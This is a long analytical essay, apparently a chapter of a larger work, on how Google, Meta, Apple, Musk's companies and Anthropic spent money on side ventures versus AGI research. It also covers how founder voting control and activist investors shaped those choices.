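Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind. According to Gwern, Pichai ordered the merger and told DeepMind to concentrate on building a language model that could beat ChatGPT. That model became Gemini. Gwern also says this ended work on Gato, a DeepMind project to train one model to chat, play games and control robots. Gato was arguably closer to DeepMind's original aim than a chatbot. Google had agreed when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that the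 lab would run its own research, but by 2023 competition from OpenAI largely determined what the lab worked on.

DeepMind and Google Brain had both turned towards larger models before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't explain the whole change. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, so it must have planned the model, and had probably trained it, before anyone knew that the chatbot would succeed. But the first model that clearly used more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 came from Google, which trained it after reorganising its labs to compete with ChatGPT.

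Meta changed less abruptly. In 2022 its AI lab was already buying large numbers of chips and publishing research on large models. Gwern was puzzled that the lab hadn't gone further, but noted that LeCun scoffed at scaling and Zuckerberg seemed to be directing everything towards virtual worlds. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models for researchers, and Zuckerberg announced a new group to put generative AI into the company's products.

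Meta later made its models free to download. Rivals could copy them, but that cost Meta relatively little because it made its money from advertising, not from selling access to AI. It also spent less on each model than its rivals. By April 2024 it had released a dozen large downloadable models, and Rahman and colleagues found that no downloadable model from any company had used more than about 12 times GPT-3's compute. Meta passed 100 times in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 120 times GPT-3's compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Four years earlier, Jones had expected Facebook to pass 100 times within months.

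## What else did the companies and their founders spend on?

In 2020, Andy Jones expected Facebook to build a $1 billion language model within months. Facebook lost $6.6 billion that year on virtual reality headsets and related products, so the model would have cost about 15% as much. Alphabet was paying for driverless cars and research on ageing, and Apple was trying to build a car. Some founders also put their own money into rockets, fusion power and life extension.

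Several of these projects ran for a decade or more without making a profit, so it is hard to argue that the companies ignored AGI because they were impatient.

| Venture | Who paid | Years | Known cost | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Labs | Meta | 2014– | $101 billion in losses since 2019 | Virtual reality, smart glasses | Shifting to glasses that run AI |
| Waymo | Alphabet, outside investors | 2009– | Over $25 billion raised since 2020 | Driverless cars | Paid rides in several US cities |
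| Calico | Alphabet, AbbVie | 2013– | Up to $1.5 billion planned in 2014 | Treatments for ageing | No approved drug |
| Loon | Alphabet, SoftBank | 2011–2021 | Not published | Internet access from balloons | Closed |
| Apple car | Apple | 2014–2024 | About $10 billion | Electric, self-driving car | Cancelled |
| Blue Origin | Jeff Bezos | 2000– | About $1 billion a year by 2017 | Space travel | Reached orbit in 2025 |
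| Altos Labs | Bezos (reportedly) and others | 2022– | $3 billion at launch | Reversing ageing in cells | No approved treatment |
| Helion | Sam Altman and others | 2013– | $375 million from Altman in 2021 | Fusion power | First commercial plant begun in 2025 |
| Retro Biosciences | Altman | 2021– | $180 million | Ten more years of healthy life | No approved treatment |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The Reality Labs figure is an operating loss, or what the division spent minus what it earned. The figure for Apple's car is an estimate from news reports. Most of the others are sums that investors put in or promised, and the ventures may not have spent it all.

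### Reality Labs

Facebook entered virtual reality by buying Oculus in 2014, soon after it failed to buy DeepMind. In October 2021 it renamed itself Meta, after the metaverse, a shared virtual world that people would enter through headsets. It also began publishing separate results for Reality Labs, which makes its headsets. According to CoinDesk's *Meta Reports Loss of $10.2B on Augmented/Virtual Reality Operations in 2021* (2022), Meta wanted to show investors how much it was spending on a division it considered key to the future of socialising online.

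Zuckerberg thought the metaverse could be worth trillions of dollars by 2030. He also had a defensive reason to invest, because Facebook and Instagram run mostly on phones whose software Apple and Google control. Meta (2022) warned investors that Apple's iPhone software changes would hurt its advertising growth. Meta could set its own rules if people moved from phones to its headsets.

The division lost $4.5 billion in 2019, and its losses grew every year until 2025.

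| Year | Reality Labs revenue | Reality Labs loss | Loss as a share of the apps' profit | Spent on share buybacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.1 billion | $6.6 billion | 17% | $6.3 billion |
| 2021 | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion | 18% | $44.5 billion |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion | 32% | $28.0 billion |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion | 26% | $19.8 billion |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion | 20% | $30.1 billion |
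| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion | 19% | $26.2 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $0.8 billion | $8.6 billion | 17% | $0 |

TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Reality Labs lost nearly $88 billion from the last quarter of 2020 to June 2026. From 2019 through the third quarter of 2026, when it lost $4.1 billion, the division spent roughly $114 billion and took in less than $14 billion, for a total loss of about $101 billion. Its annual loss nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, while its revenue fell slightly.

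Meta could absorb the losses because its apps, chiefly Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned more than Reality Labs lost. In most years, the losses equaled 17% to 20% of the apps' operating profit. In 2022, Meta reported, the apps' profit fell by a quarter to $42.7 billion, while Reality Labs' loss grew to almost a third of that amount. The share was about a quarter in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that in February 2023 Zuckerberg still described the metaverse as a top priority and told investors, "Our priorities haven't changed since last year." He set up Meta's generative AI group the same month.

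The metaverse remained a priority at Meta for almost three more years. In November 2025, while reviewing the next year's budget with his executives, Zuckerberg asked for cuts of 10% across the company and deeper ones at Reality Labs, because competition in virtual reality had not developed as Meta expected (Fortune (2025)). When the news came out in December, Meta's shares rose more than 4%, which added about $69 billion to its market value. An analyst called the move smart but late.

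For investors who want a return of 10% a year, a gain of $69 billion makes sense if they expected Meta to save about $7 billion a year permanently, more than a third of Reality Labs' 2025 loss. But according to Fortune (2025), Meta had already said that it was moving the money to AI glasses and other wearables, where it saw more momentum, and planned no broader changes.

In January 2026 Meta began cutting more than 1,000 jobs at Reality Labs, about 10% of the division. A spokesperson said the company would reinvest the savings in wearables (KTVU's *Meta cuts over 1,000 jobs in major metaverse retreat* (2026)). Meta also closed game studios, raised headset prices and limited work on Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, to basic maintenance. The cuts mostly moved money from one kind of hardware to another, and Meta (2026) reported a first-half loss for the division of $8.65 billion, compared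 with $8.74 billion a year earlier.

The new hardware depends much more on AI. In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta's AI model, Muse, would be "the centerpiece of our vision" for wearables. The company announced camera-free smart glasses and the Muse Charm, a small device for talking to Muse without a phone. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the Charm went from concept to finished device in less than a year. Reality Labs, which had spent years on headsets that few people bought, was now building devices much faster to give people access to a language model.

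Work on virtual reality is continuing, but more slowly. Meta plans to sell virtual reality glasses for $1,300 in spring 2027. They weigh about 100 grams and connect by cable to a small separate computer. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) notes that Meta has not announced another Quest, its cheaper headset for games. As recently as July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was building several new headsets, according to GamesRadar+'s *No pressure Steam Frame*.

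Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Zuckerberg says it should then move towards profitability. Spending on glasses that run Muse is spending on AI products rather than AGI research.

### Alphabet's Other Bets

Alphabet reports many of its ventures outside Google's main business together as Other Bets, which lose much less than Reality Labs. In the last quarter of 2021, Other Bets lost $1.45 billion and Reality Labs lost $3.3 billion, St Vincent Times reported. Until early 2023, Other Bets also included DeepMind, so Alphabet's accounts grouped its AGI lab with driverless cars and medical research. Without DeepMind, Other Bets lost about $4.1 billion in 2023 and $4.4 billion in 2024, roughly a quarter of Reality Labs' losses in those years.

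Alphabet's Loon used balloons in the stratosphere as phone masts to connect remote places to the internet. It started a commercial service in Kenya in 2020, but Alphabet closed it in January 2021. Loon's chief executive said it hadn't found a way to make its costs low enough for a lasting business. Many of the people it was meant to reach couldn't pay much for a connection, so better balloons alone might not have saved it. Some of its technology is still used by Taara, which sends data by laser beam and became an independent company in 2025.

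Calico studies the biology of ageing. The drug company AbbVie agreed in 2014 to share its costs, and the two planned to spend up to $1.5 billion between them. In January 2025, one of their drug candidates failed in a trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Calico has no approved drug after more than a decade, but drug research often takes that long. AbbVie's money reduced the amount Alphabet had to spend during that time.

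Waymo has been the most successful of these ventures. It began as a Google project in 2009 and now carries paying passengers in cars without drivers. It started raising money from outside investors in 2020, and in February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, part of it from Alphabet. Waymo is easier to defend as an investment than Reality Labs because outside investors chose to put money into it, whereas Meta has funded Reality Labs from its own advertising profits. Alphabet also stopped funding Loon, another long-running project, after its business case failed.

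### Apple

Apple started work on a car in about 2014. Its managers repeatedly changed their minds about whether to build a fully self-driving vehicle or a more conventional electric car. In February 2024, Apple told the project's staff of about 2,000 that the project was ending. Apple had never sold a car or publicly confirmed that it was building one. According to news reports, the project cost more than $10 billion, about a tenth of Reality Labs' losses.

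Apple also spent little on the car compared with what it returned to shareholders. In its 2024 financial year, Apple spent $95 billion on share buybacks, slightly more than its entire profit. The car's ten-year budget would have paid for less than six weeks of those buybacks. Apple spent about $31 billion on research and development, most of it presumably for products such as the iPhone, and only $9.4 billion on capital expenditure. Meta spent four times as much on capital expenditure in 2024, with less than half of Apple's revenue.

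Apple needs fewer data centres than the hyperscalers because it doesn't rent out computing power. It runs many of its AI features on the customer's phone or computer, and it can rent extra capacity from other companies. It trains its own language models, but they have lagged behind the best. In 2024 it let users of its assistant, Siri, send questions to ChatGPT, and in 2025 it had to delay a more capable version of Siri. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini.

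Earlier news reports had put the price at about $1 billion a year, or about four days of Apple's share buybacks at the 2024 rate. Google pays Apple far more to be the default search engine on Apple devices. It paid $20 billion in 2022, according to evidence in an antitrust case against Google.

Apple's approach resembles the alternative Salant described, which is to buy the result of someone else's research. Several labs compete to make the best model, so Apple can switch if one becomes too expensive. It also controls the phones on which people use the models. A better chatbot from OpenAI or Google may make an iPhone more useful, but it could replace some Google searches. Apple therefore had less reason than Google to pre-empt its rivals.

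Apple's choice to buy AI models will look much less clever if people start using AI through a new kind of device, or if the best labs stop selling their models to competitors. Apple also needs enough of its own researchers to judge and adapt the models it buys, and rivals have been hiring them. Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built its language models, left for Meta in 2025. Apple has been working on smart glasses, but TechSpot writes that it has reportedly delayed them over privacy concerns.

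### Founders' private ventures

Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, when Amazon was six years old. In 2017 he said he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to pay for it. Blue Origin first put a rocket into orbit in January 2025, more than 24 years after its founding, and landed the rocket's reusable first stage that November. Musk's SpaceX reached orbit in 2008, partly because it started selling launches early and depended on that income. SpaceX has since merged with Musk's AI company, xAI.

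In 2017, Bezos spent more than seven times as much on Blue Origin as donors ever gave OpenAI's non-profit. A single founder could have covered OpenAI's shortage of money that year by selling no more shares than Bezos did. Bezos preferred to fund rockets, which had interested him since childhood.

Bezos has also reportedly invested in Altos Labs, which started in 2022 with $3 billion to study how to make old cells behave like young ones. Altos hired well-known scientists and promised them freedom to do basic research. It doesn't have an approved treatment, which is unsurprising so soon after it started.

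Altman put $375 million into the fusion company Helion in 2021 and $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten years to healthy human life. That $555 million is about four times the donations OpenAI's non-profit received. But by then OpenAI had funding from Microsoft, and Altman's personal fortune could not have paid for many large models.

Both of Altman's companies have since developed links to AI. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028 and started building the fusion plant in 2025. No company has yet sold electricity from fusion, so the 2028 date is ambitious. Retro worked with OpenAI on GPT-4b micro, a language model for designing proteins. *Pathways to AGI* describes commentary that presents the model as the basis of Retro's business. Altman therefore had a stake in a company that benefited from OpenAI's research, whatever he thought about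 the chances of reaching AGI.

In November 2025, news outlets reported that Bezos had become co-chief executive of a new AI company, Project Prometheus. It was his first chief executive job since he stepped down at Amazon in 2021. The company had $6.2 billion, partly from him, to develop AI for engineering and manufacturing, including spacecraft. That was nearly ten times what Google had paid for DeepMind. But Prometheus's stated aim is narrower than AGI, and the company may be closer to Blue Origin's interests than to OpenAI's.

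### Did these ventures take money from AGI research?

Apple's car project may have kept some engineers from working on AI. When Apple cancelled the car, it moved many of the project's staff to its AI division, where they could presumably have worked earlier. Self-driving cars also drew at least one researcher away from an AGI lab when Andrej Karpathy left OpenAI for Tesla in 2017.

Mark Zuckerberg decides how much Meta spends on both headsets and AI. In October 2026, he told investors that he still believed in virtual reality but would slow investment in it to "focus on delivering personal super intelligence first", according to GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*.

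However, Meta's accounts for earlier years suggest that it had enough money for both Reality Labs and larger AI models. In 2021 it lost $10 billion on Reality Labs and spent $44.5 billion on buybacks, which it could have spent on larger models instead. From 2020 to 2025 it spent $155 billion on buybacks and lost $84 billion on Reality Labs, so buybacks were the larger alternative to AGI research at Meta, as they were at Apple.

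The argument is hardest to make for 2022, when Meta's profit fell and Reality Labs' losses grew. But Meta spent $28 billion on buybacks that year and raised its capital expenditure from $19 billion to $32 billion. At the start of the year, it told investors that its budget included a significant increase for AI and that Reality Labs needed little computing capacity. A year later, it lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2023 by $4 billion because it had designed cheaper data centres. It also said that nearly all its capital expenditure supported its apps, so Reality Labs can't have taken many chips from Meta's AI researchers.

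Reality Labs may have taken engineers and Zuckerberg's attention away from AI, which would be harder to measure than spending. The division's costs are mostly outside capital expenditure, so Meta's statements about data centres don't show whether it competed with AI for staff. Gwern's impression of Zuckerberg's priorities in 2022 fits this explanation.

Some of the other ventures also helped AI research. Driverless cars gave companies a reason to improve image recognition and to train programs that act in the physical world. Shortly before Loon closed, its engineers and Google's AI researchers published a reinforcement-learning program that steered balloons by moving them between winds. General AI research could also help the other ventures. In 2024 Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving system on top of Gemini, which was developed long after Waymo's project began.

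Money became a more serious constraint for Meta in late 2025. Meta (2026) reported no buybacks in the last quarter of that year, and it made none in the first half of 2026, when spending on AI was using up most of its spare cash. Meta was now more likely to have to borrow the money it spent on headsets or take it from something else. But the planned reduction in Reality Labs' losses would save only $3 billion to $4 billion in 2027, less than 3% of the $145 billion Meta may spend on capital expenditure in 2026. Closing the division completely would save about 13% of that amount.

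## Who decides where the money goes?

Meta could stop funding headsets and spend the money on AI, or return it to shareholders, but only if Mark Zuckerberg agrees. He owns less than a seventh of the company but has more than 60% of the votes. Shareholders at large companies elect directors rather than vote on budgets. The directors choose the chief executive and can dismiss one whose spending they dislike. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes are enough to elect the directors, so he has little reason to fear dismissal.

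### Votes at Meta and Alphabet

Zuckerberg controls Meta through dual-class shares, which give founders a larger share of the votes than of the stock. He holds almost all of Meta's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that anyone can buy carry one. The figures below come from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting.

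| | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, all holders | 2,196 million | 2,196 million |
| Class B, all holders | 342 million | 3,424 million |
| Total | 2,538 million | 5,620 million |
| Zuckerberg | 342 million (13.5%) | 3,419 million (60.8%) |

Class B shares normally become Class A shares when their owner sells them. If everyone else holds one-vote shares, a founder needs about 9.1% of the company for a majority of the votes. Zuckerberg could therefore sell almost a third of his shares and still outvote all other shareholders combined.

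In May 2026, shareholders rejected a proposal against the dual-class structure by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, about 85% of the other votes were in favour. If he also cast all his votes in the election of directors, roughly four-fifths of the other votes supported his re-election. Most investors seem to want the power to remove Zuckerberg but not to use it yet.

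Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Neither has a majority alone, so they control Alphabet only while they agree. Alphabet pays its staff in a third class of shares that carries no votes, which dilutes the founders' ownership every year but not their share of the votes. Meta's employees receive shares with votes, so Zuckerberg's majority shrinks slightly as Meta issues them.

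A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote got 31% of the vote in June 2026. According to the analysis, an estimated 96% of the votes outside Class B supported it, assuming that every Class B holder voted against it. If any Class B holders voted for it, the share would be lower.

Meta's board defends dual-class shares by saying they let directors and managers focus on the long term. Railpen (2023), which invests British railway workers' pensions, objects that Alphabet's unequal votes insulate managers from shareholders' concerns. Both can be true, because the control that lets a founder ignore impatient investors also lets the founder ignore those who have noticed a mistake.

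### Companies without a controlling founder

Every Microsoft, Amazon and Apple share carries one vote. Jeff Bezos owns less than a tenth of Amazon, and Satya Nadella owns well under 1% of Microsoft. Managers at both companies have to keep the confidence of their boards, which outside investors could replace.

Investors with small stakes can have a lot of influence. In August 2013 ValueAct, an investment firm with about 0.8% of Microsoft, won the option of a seat on its board. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, had announced his retirement a week earlier. Apple greatly increased its share buybacks in the same period, while the investor Carl Icahn was campaigning for larger ones.

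Microsoft invested in OpenAI even though Bill Gates opposed it. Gates held little more than 1% of Microsoft's shares by 2019. At a company controlled by its founder, the founder's opposition would probably have stopped the investment.

A company doesn't need founder control to spend heavily on AI. Founders don't control Microsoft or Amazon, yet both are among the four companies together spending over $700 billion in 2026. Founder control may still affect how long a company keeps funding a project that investors dislike. Reality Labs lost money for years while Meta's shareholders complained, and a hired chief executive would probably have lost the job over it.

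### Do founders spend more on research?

Rüdiger Fahlenbrach compared large American companies from 1993 to 2002, about 11% of which still had a founder as chief executive. In a 2009 paper, he reported that founder-led companies spent more on R&D and capital expenditure than the others. An equal investment in each founder-led company would have beaten a market benchmark by 8.3% a year, or 4.4% after allowing for the type of company, its industry and its chief executive's characteristics.

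Joon Mahn Lee, Jongsoo Kim and Joonhyung Bae found that founder-run companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, produced 31% more patents than the others when patents cited by later ones are counted more heavily.

Neither comparison proves that founders cause the difference. Founder-led companies tend to be younger and to work in fields where companies generally do more research. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira also found that good performance makes a founder less likely to remain chief executive, so a simple comparison can understate what founders contribute. To account for this, they used facts that a company's recent results couldn't have changed, such as how many founders it had and how many of them had died. They still found that founders improved performance, though that is not the same as doing more research.

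Lee, Kim and Bae later studied companies whose chief executives died suddenly, because such deaths are unrelated to a company's research plans. Again, innovation was stronger under founders. This is better evidence that founders increase innovation, but few chief executives die suddenly, and a founder's death may disrupt a company in ways that a planned departure wouldn't.

Research on dual-class shares is less favourable. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that the wider the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the stock, the more often companies make acquisitions that reduce shareholder value, and the less each dollar of capital expenditure adds to it. For Zuckerberg, the gap is 47 percentage points. The finding fits Jensen's theory about managers with spare cash. Lindsay Baran, Arno Forst and Tony Via did link dual-class shares to more and better patents,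 but the advantage faded within about ten years of a company going public. Google, public for 22 years, and Meta, public for 14, are both past that point.

Here too, companies choose their own structure. A founder with an unusually promising business can insist on extra votes, and a founder who plans long, risky projects has more reason to ask for them. Either could produce a link between dual-class shares and innovation even if the extra votes had no effect. Fahlenbrach's data also end before Google sold shares to the public in 2004. R&D expense and patents mostly measure work on products, so these studies are only indirect evidence about AGI research.

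### Altimeter's letter to Meta

On 24 October 2022, Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Zuckerberg and Meta's board. Altimeter owned about 0.1% of Meta, according to Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022). Meta's shares had fallen 55% in 18 months, compared with an average of 19% for other large technology companies.

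The Deep Dive's *Activist Investor To Meta* quotes much of the letter. Gerstner wanted Meta to double its free cash flow to $40 billion a year by making three cuts:

| Proposed cut | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| Reduce staff costs by at least 20% | $10 billion |
| Reduce capital expenditure from $30 billion to $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Limit metaverse spending to $5 billion | $5 billion |

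He was most scathing about the metaverse. Meta had said it would spend $10 billion to $15 billion a year on a project that might take a decade to produce results, and he called a total of over $100 billion "super-sized and terrifying, even by Silicon Valley standards". He argued that a 20% cut in staff costs would only return them to their level in mid-2021, when nobody thought Meta had too few people. He wrote that he had no demands, and with 0.1% of the shares in a company Zuckerberg controlled, he had little power to enforce any.

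Gerstner praised Meta's AI investment as well timed, yet the capital expenditure he wanted to reduce was paying for it. Two days after the letter, Zuckerberg told investors that the surge in capital expenditure was "largely due to building out our AI infrastructure" (*Third Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call*, 2022). On the same call, finance chief Dave Wehner said he expected capital expenditure of $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, with AI responsible for substantially all of the growth. Meta was increasing the spending Gerstner had asked it to cut, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value the next day.

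Zuckerberg was mostly buying computers for AI products that had little to do with AGI. Wehner said the AI would improve Facebook's feed, advertising and Meta's short videos, called Reels. Zuckerberg had three priorities for 2023: the system that recommends Reels and other posts; advertising and business messaging; and the metaverse.

But computers bought for one purpose can serve another. In April 2024, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had fallen behind TikTok because it had too few chips for recommending videos. He decided to order twice as many as Meta needed to catch up, in case another use arose, which it soon did with large language models. If Meta had followed Gerstner's advice on capital expenditure, it might have had fewer chips for its Llama models.

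Meta still had $41.8 billion in cash and securities when Gerstner wrote, but its free cash flow in the third quarter of 2022 was only $173 million. That quarter it spent $6.5 billion on buybacks and borrowed $10 billion in its first bond sale. It announced 11,000 job cuts in November and another 10,000 in March 2023. By the end of 2023 it had 67,317 employees, 22% fewer than a year earlier. Capital expenditure fell to $28.1 billion in 2023, about halfway between the 2022 total and Gerstner's target. Zuckerberg ignored the advice on the metaverse, and Reality Labs lost more in 2023 than in 2022.

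Meta's free cash flow reached $43 billion in 2023, more than Gerstner had hoped for. Lower capital expenditure contributed only about $4 billion of the increase, according to Meta's accounts. Higher cash from operations contributed more than $20 billion, because revenue grew 16% while total costs rose just 1%. The job cuts helped hold down costs, and the AI that Gerstner had praised probably helped raise advertising revenue, though Meta doesn't report its effect separately from that of a stronger economy.

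Gerstner's letter was probably not the main reason for the cuts, since Meta had already slowed its hiring that summer. Nobody can dismiss Zuckerberg, but he still had reasons to care about the share price. Its fall hurt employees, who receive part of their pay in shares, and cost him a great deal of his own fortune.

### TCI's letter to Alphabet

Three weeks later, on 15 November, Christopher Hohn wrote to Sundar Pichai. Hohn's London hedge fund, TCI, held $6 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.27% of the company. He said Alphabet had too many employees and paid them too much. The company had increased its workforce by 20% a year since 2017, and in the latest quarter its costs had grown by 18% and its revenue by only 6%, PYMNTS reported.

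Bloomberg reported that Hohn wanted fewer staff, a public target for profit margins, larger buybacks and smaller losses in Other Bets, the group of ventures that includes Waymo. He acknowledged that Alphabet employed some of the most talented scientists, but said they were only a fraction of its workforce (quoted in Invezz, 2022). His complaint about pay mainly concerned employees outside engineering. DeepMind's losses were part of Other Bets at the time, so a general cut to that group could still have affected AGI research.

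Alphabet had announced in October that it would cut hiring by more than half. On 20 January 2023 it said that it would cut 12,000 jobs. Hohn wrote again the same day, saying he was encouraged but Alphabet should go much further. He wanted a workforce of about 150,000. Fortune (2023) noted that Alphabet had hired more than 30,000 people in the first nine months of 2022, so the cuts reversed less than half of that growth. Alphabet ended 2023 with roughly 182,500 employees, a fall of only 4%.

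Hohn had more success with buybacks for a while. Alphabet spent over $60 billion a year on them in 2023 and 2024, and paid its first dividend in 2024. In 2025 it reduced buybacks to $45.7 billion, while its capital expenditure was nearly three times the 2023 figure. Other Bets lost $7.5 billion that year, even though it no longer included DeepMind. Hohn's doubts about Waymo also look mistaken now, given what outside investors have since paid for a share of it.

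Both investors wrote just before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. They wanted lower costs at companies that had hired very quickly, but neither asked for less AI research. They largely got the lower costs for a year or so, and then Meta and Alphabet raised their AI spending far above 2022 levels.

### The reasons founders give

In 2000, long before Google had a serious rival in AI, Page said that "artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google" because a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web. In their letter to investors before Google's 2004 share sale, Page and Brin wrote that they would fund projects with a 10% chance of earning $1 billion over the long term. Such a project is worth $100 million on average, so funding it is an ordinary bet with a good expected return, but many managers avoid projects that will fail nine times out of ten. Page and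 Brin also warned that investors in Google were betting on its founders.

These statements are good evidence of sincere belief, since Page had no AI spending to justify in 2000. Google's purchase of DeepMind is also consistent with that belief. But it did not lead Google to build a much larger version of GPT-3 in 2020. Page and Brin had given up their management jobs in December 2019, though they still had the votes to order a large project at any time. They became closely involved again when a competitor threatened Google, and Pichai brought them back for advice on AI in the weeks after ChatGPT came out.

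In February 2025 Brin told the staff working on Gemini that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended a 60-hour week. The investor Gavin Baker has said that Page told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose, but this account is second-hand, and Page may not have meant the remark literally.

In September 2025, Zuckerberg was asked whether Meta might be spending too much. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that the risk of moving too slowly was higher. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be badly placed for what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

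Zuckerberg's argument assumes that superintelligence would be valuable, that it may be near, and that a company that reaches it late will lose much of the value. If several labs reach it at about the same time and compete on price, getting there first may be worth much less than he thinks. He didn't say how likely he thought it was that superintelligence would arrive early, which an investor would need to know to check the calculation.

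Zuckerberg would also bear only part of the cost of a mistake. If Meta wasted $200 billion, his 13.5% share of the loss would be about $27 billion, and other shareholders would lose the remaining $173 billion without having a say. He would receive the same 13.5% of any profit, so his financial interests match theirs. But he alone would have the prestige and power of running the company that built superintelligence. He is already one of the richest people in the world, so he may value that more than another few billion dollars.

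Zuckerberg seemed just as enthusiastic about other technologies when he met Hassabis, and he later renamed his company after the metaverse. Both are evidence against a long-held belief in AGI. Rivalry better explains when he turned to superintelligence, though he could have sincerely changed his mind, as many researchers did.

Pichai gave investors a more cautious reason in July 2024. He said that for Google "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", and that if it built too much, it could use the data centres for something else. This is a strong argument for a company that rents out computing power and has products with billions of users, and it doesn't depend on believing in AGI. Meta was less protected when Zuckerberg spoke, because it had no comparable cloud business to rent out its spare capacity.

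Part of Pichai's 2022 award depended on how Alphabet's shares performed from 2023 to 2025 compared with those of other very large American companies. They did so well that he earned the maximum, about 1.35 million shares, worth $423 million at the end of 2025, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Investors mostly wanted cuts in 2022 and rewarded AI spending later, so an executive with this kind of award could have made the same choices whatever he thought about AGI. Zuckerberg has a salary of $1 and gets no new shares, so his existing stake is his main financial incentive.

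Page's belief in AI was probably sincere and unusually early. But both companies increased their spending most after rivals had made progress, as we would expect if they were trying to pre-empt those rivals. The role of self-interest is harder to judge because the founders stood to gain from success whatever their motives.

### Musk's companies

Elon Musk has moved AI resources between companies with different owners, including Tesla, whose shares carry one vote each. In January 2024, when he owned about 13% of Tesla, he wrote that he was uncomfortable making it a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. He had started another AI company, xAI, the year before.

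CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told NVIDIA to send 12,000 AI chips reserved for Tesla to his social network, X, which was sharing its computers with xAI. The change delayed more than $500 million of Tesla's chips by months. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. Several engineers also moved from Tesla to xAI. Musk said one of them would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

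Both explanations are plausible, but both are weakened by the fact that Musk was deciding for the company that gave up the chips and engineers as well as for the one that got them. A group of Tesla shareholders sued him that month, arguing that he had set up a competitor and diverted Tesla's talent to it.

Money has moved between the companies too. In March 2025 xAI took over X, and that summer SpaceX reportedly agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. In November, Tesla's shareholders voted on whether Tesla should invest as well. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Under Tesla's rules, abstentions count as votes against, so the proposal failed with 43% support. The vote was only advisory, and in January 2026 Tesla announced that it would invest $2 billion anyway.

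SpaceX bought xAI a few days later. The AI lab and the social network now belong to the rocket company, in which Musk has long had a large majority of the votes. Revenue from SpaceX's launches and satellite internet service can therefore help pay for training AI models, much as advertising does at Meta. Tesla is still a separate company but now has a small stake in SpaceX.

Musk had influence at Tesla without special shares. At the November meeting, shareholders approved, with more than 75% of votes cast, a pay award that could raise his stake to about the 25% he had asked for if Tesla meets very ambitious targets. Many investors thought Tesla would be worth much less without him. A founder in that position can get his way by threatening to take his ideas elsewhere, which a hired manager can rarely do.

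### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 under terms that leave its public shareholders almost no control. Fortune described the terms in October, after the company filed its plans. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a jointly owned company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders vote on.

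Even if all the other shareholders voted together, they would have only 49.9% of the votes. Zuckerberg would lose control of Meta if he sold enough of his shares, but the votes of Anthropic's founders don't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their votes. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

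Directors approve budgets and appoint the chief executive, so the trust may affect research spending more than the founders' share does. Its trustees have less to gain from a higher share price, so they may find it easier to slow down or to pay for safety research that earns nothing. They also have less to lose if Anthropic wastes money. The trust's power has no end date, but the trust can be amended, so its independence depends partly on how hard that is.

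The founders' pledges should weaken their financial motive for reckless growth, but will also widen the gap between their votes and their ownership. Masulis, Wang and Xie found that companies with a wider gap tended to make worse spending decisions. Insiders at the companies they studied could use the gap to benefit themselves. Few, if any, of those companies had a board majority chosen by trustees who owned no shares, so it is unclear how far the result applies to Anthropic.

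## How much do they spend now, and does it show that they expect AGI?

All four hyperscalers are spending more than ever, though only Meta is controlled by a single person. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion this year. That is nearly three times as much as two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

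Some forecasters treat these sums as evidence about AGI because they think companies wouldn't spend so much unless they expected something extraordinary. Whether that follows depends on what the money buys and how much it has to earn.

### Capital expenditure by company

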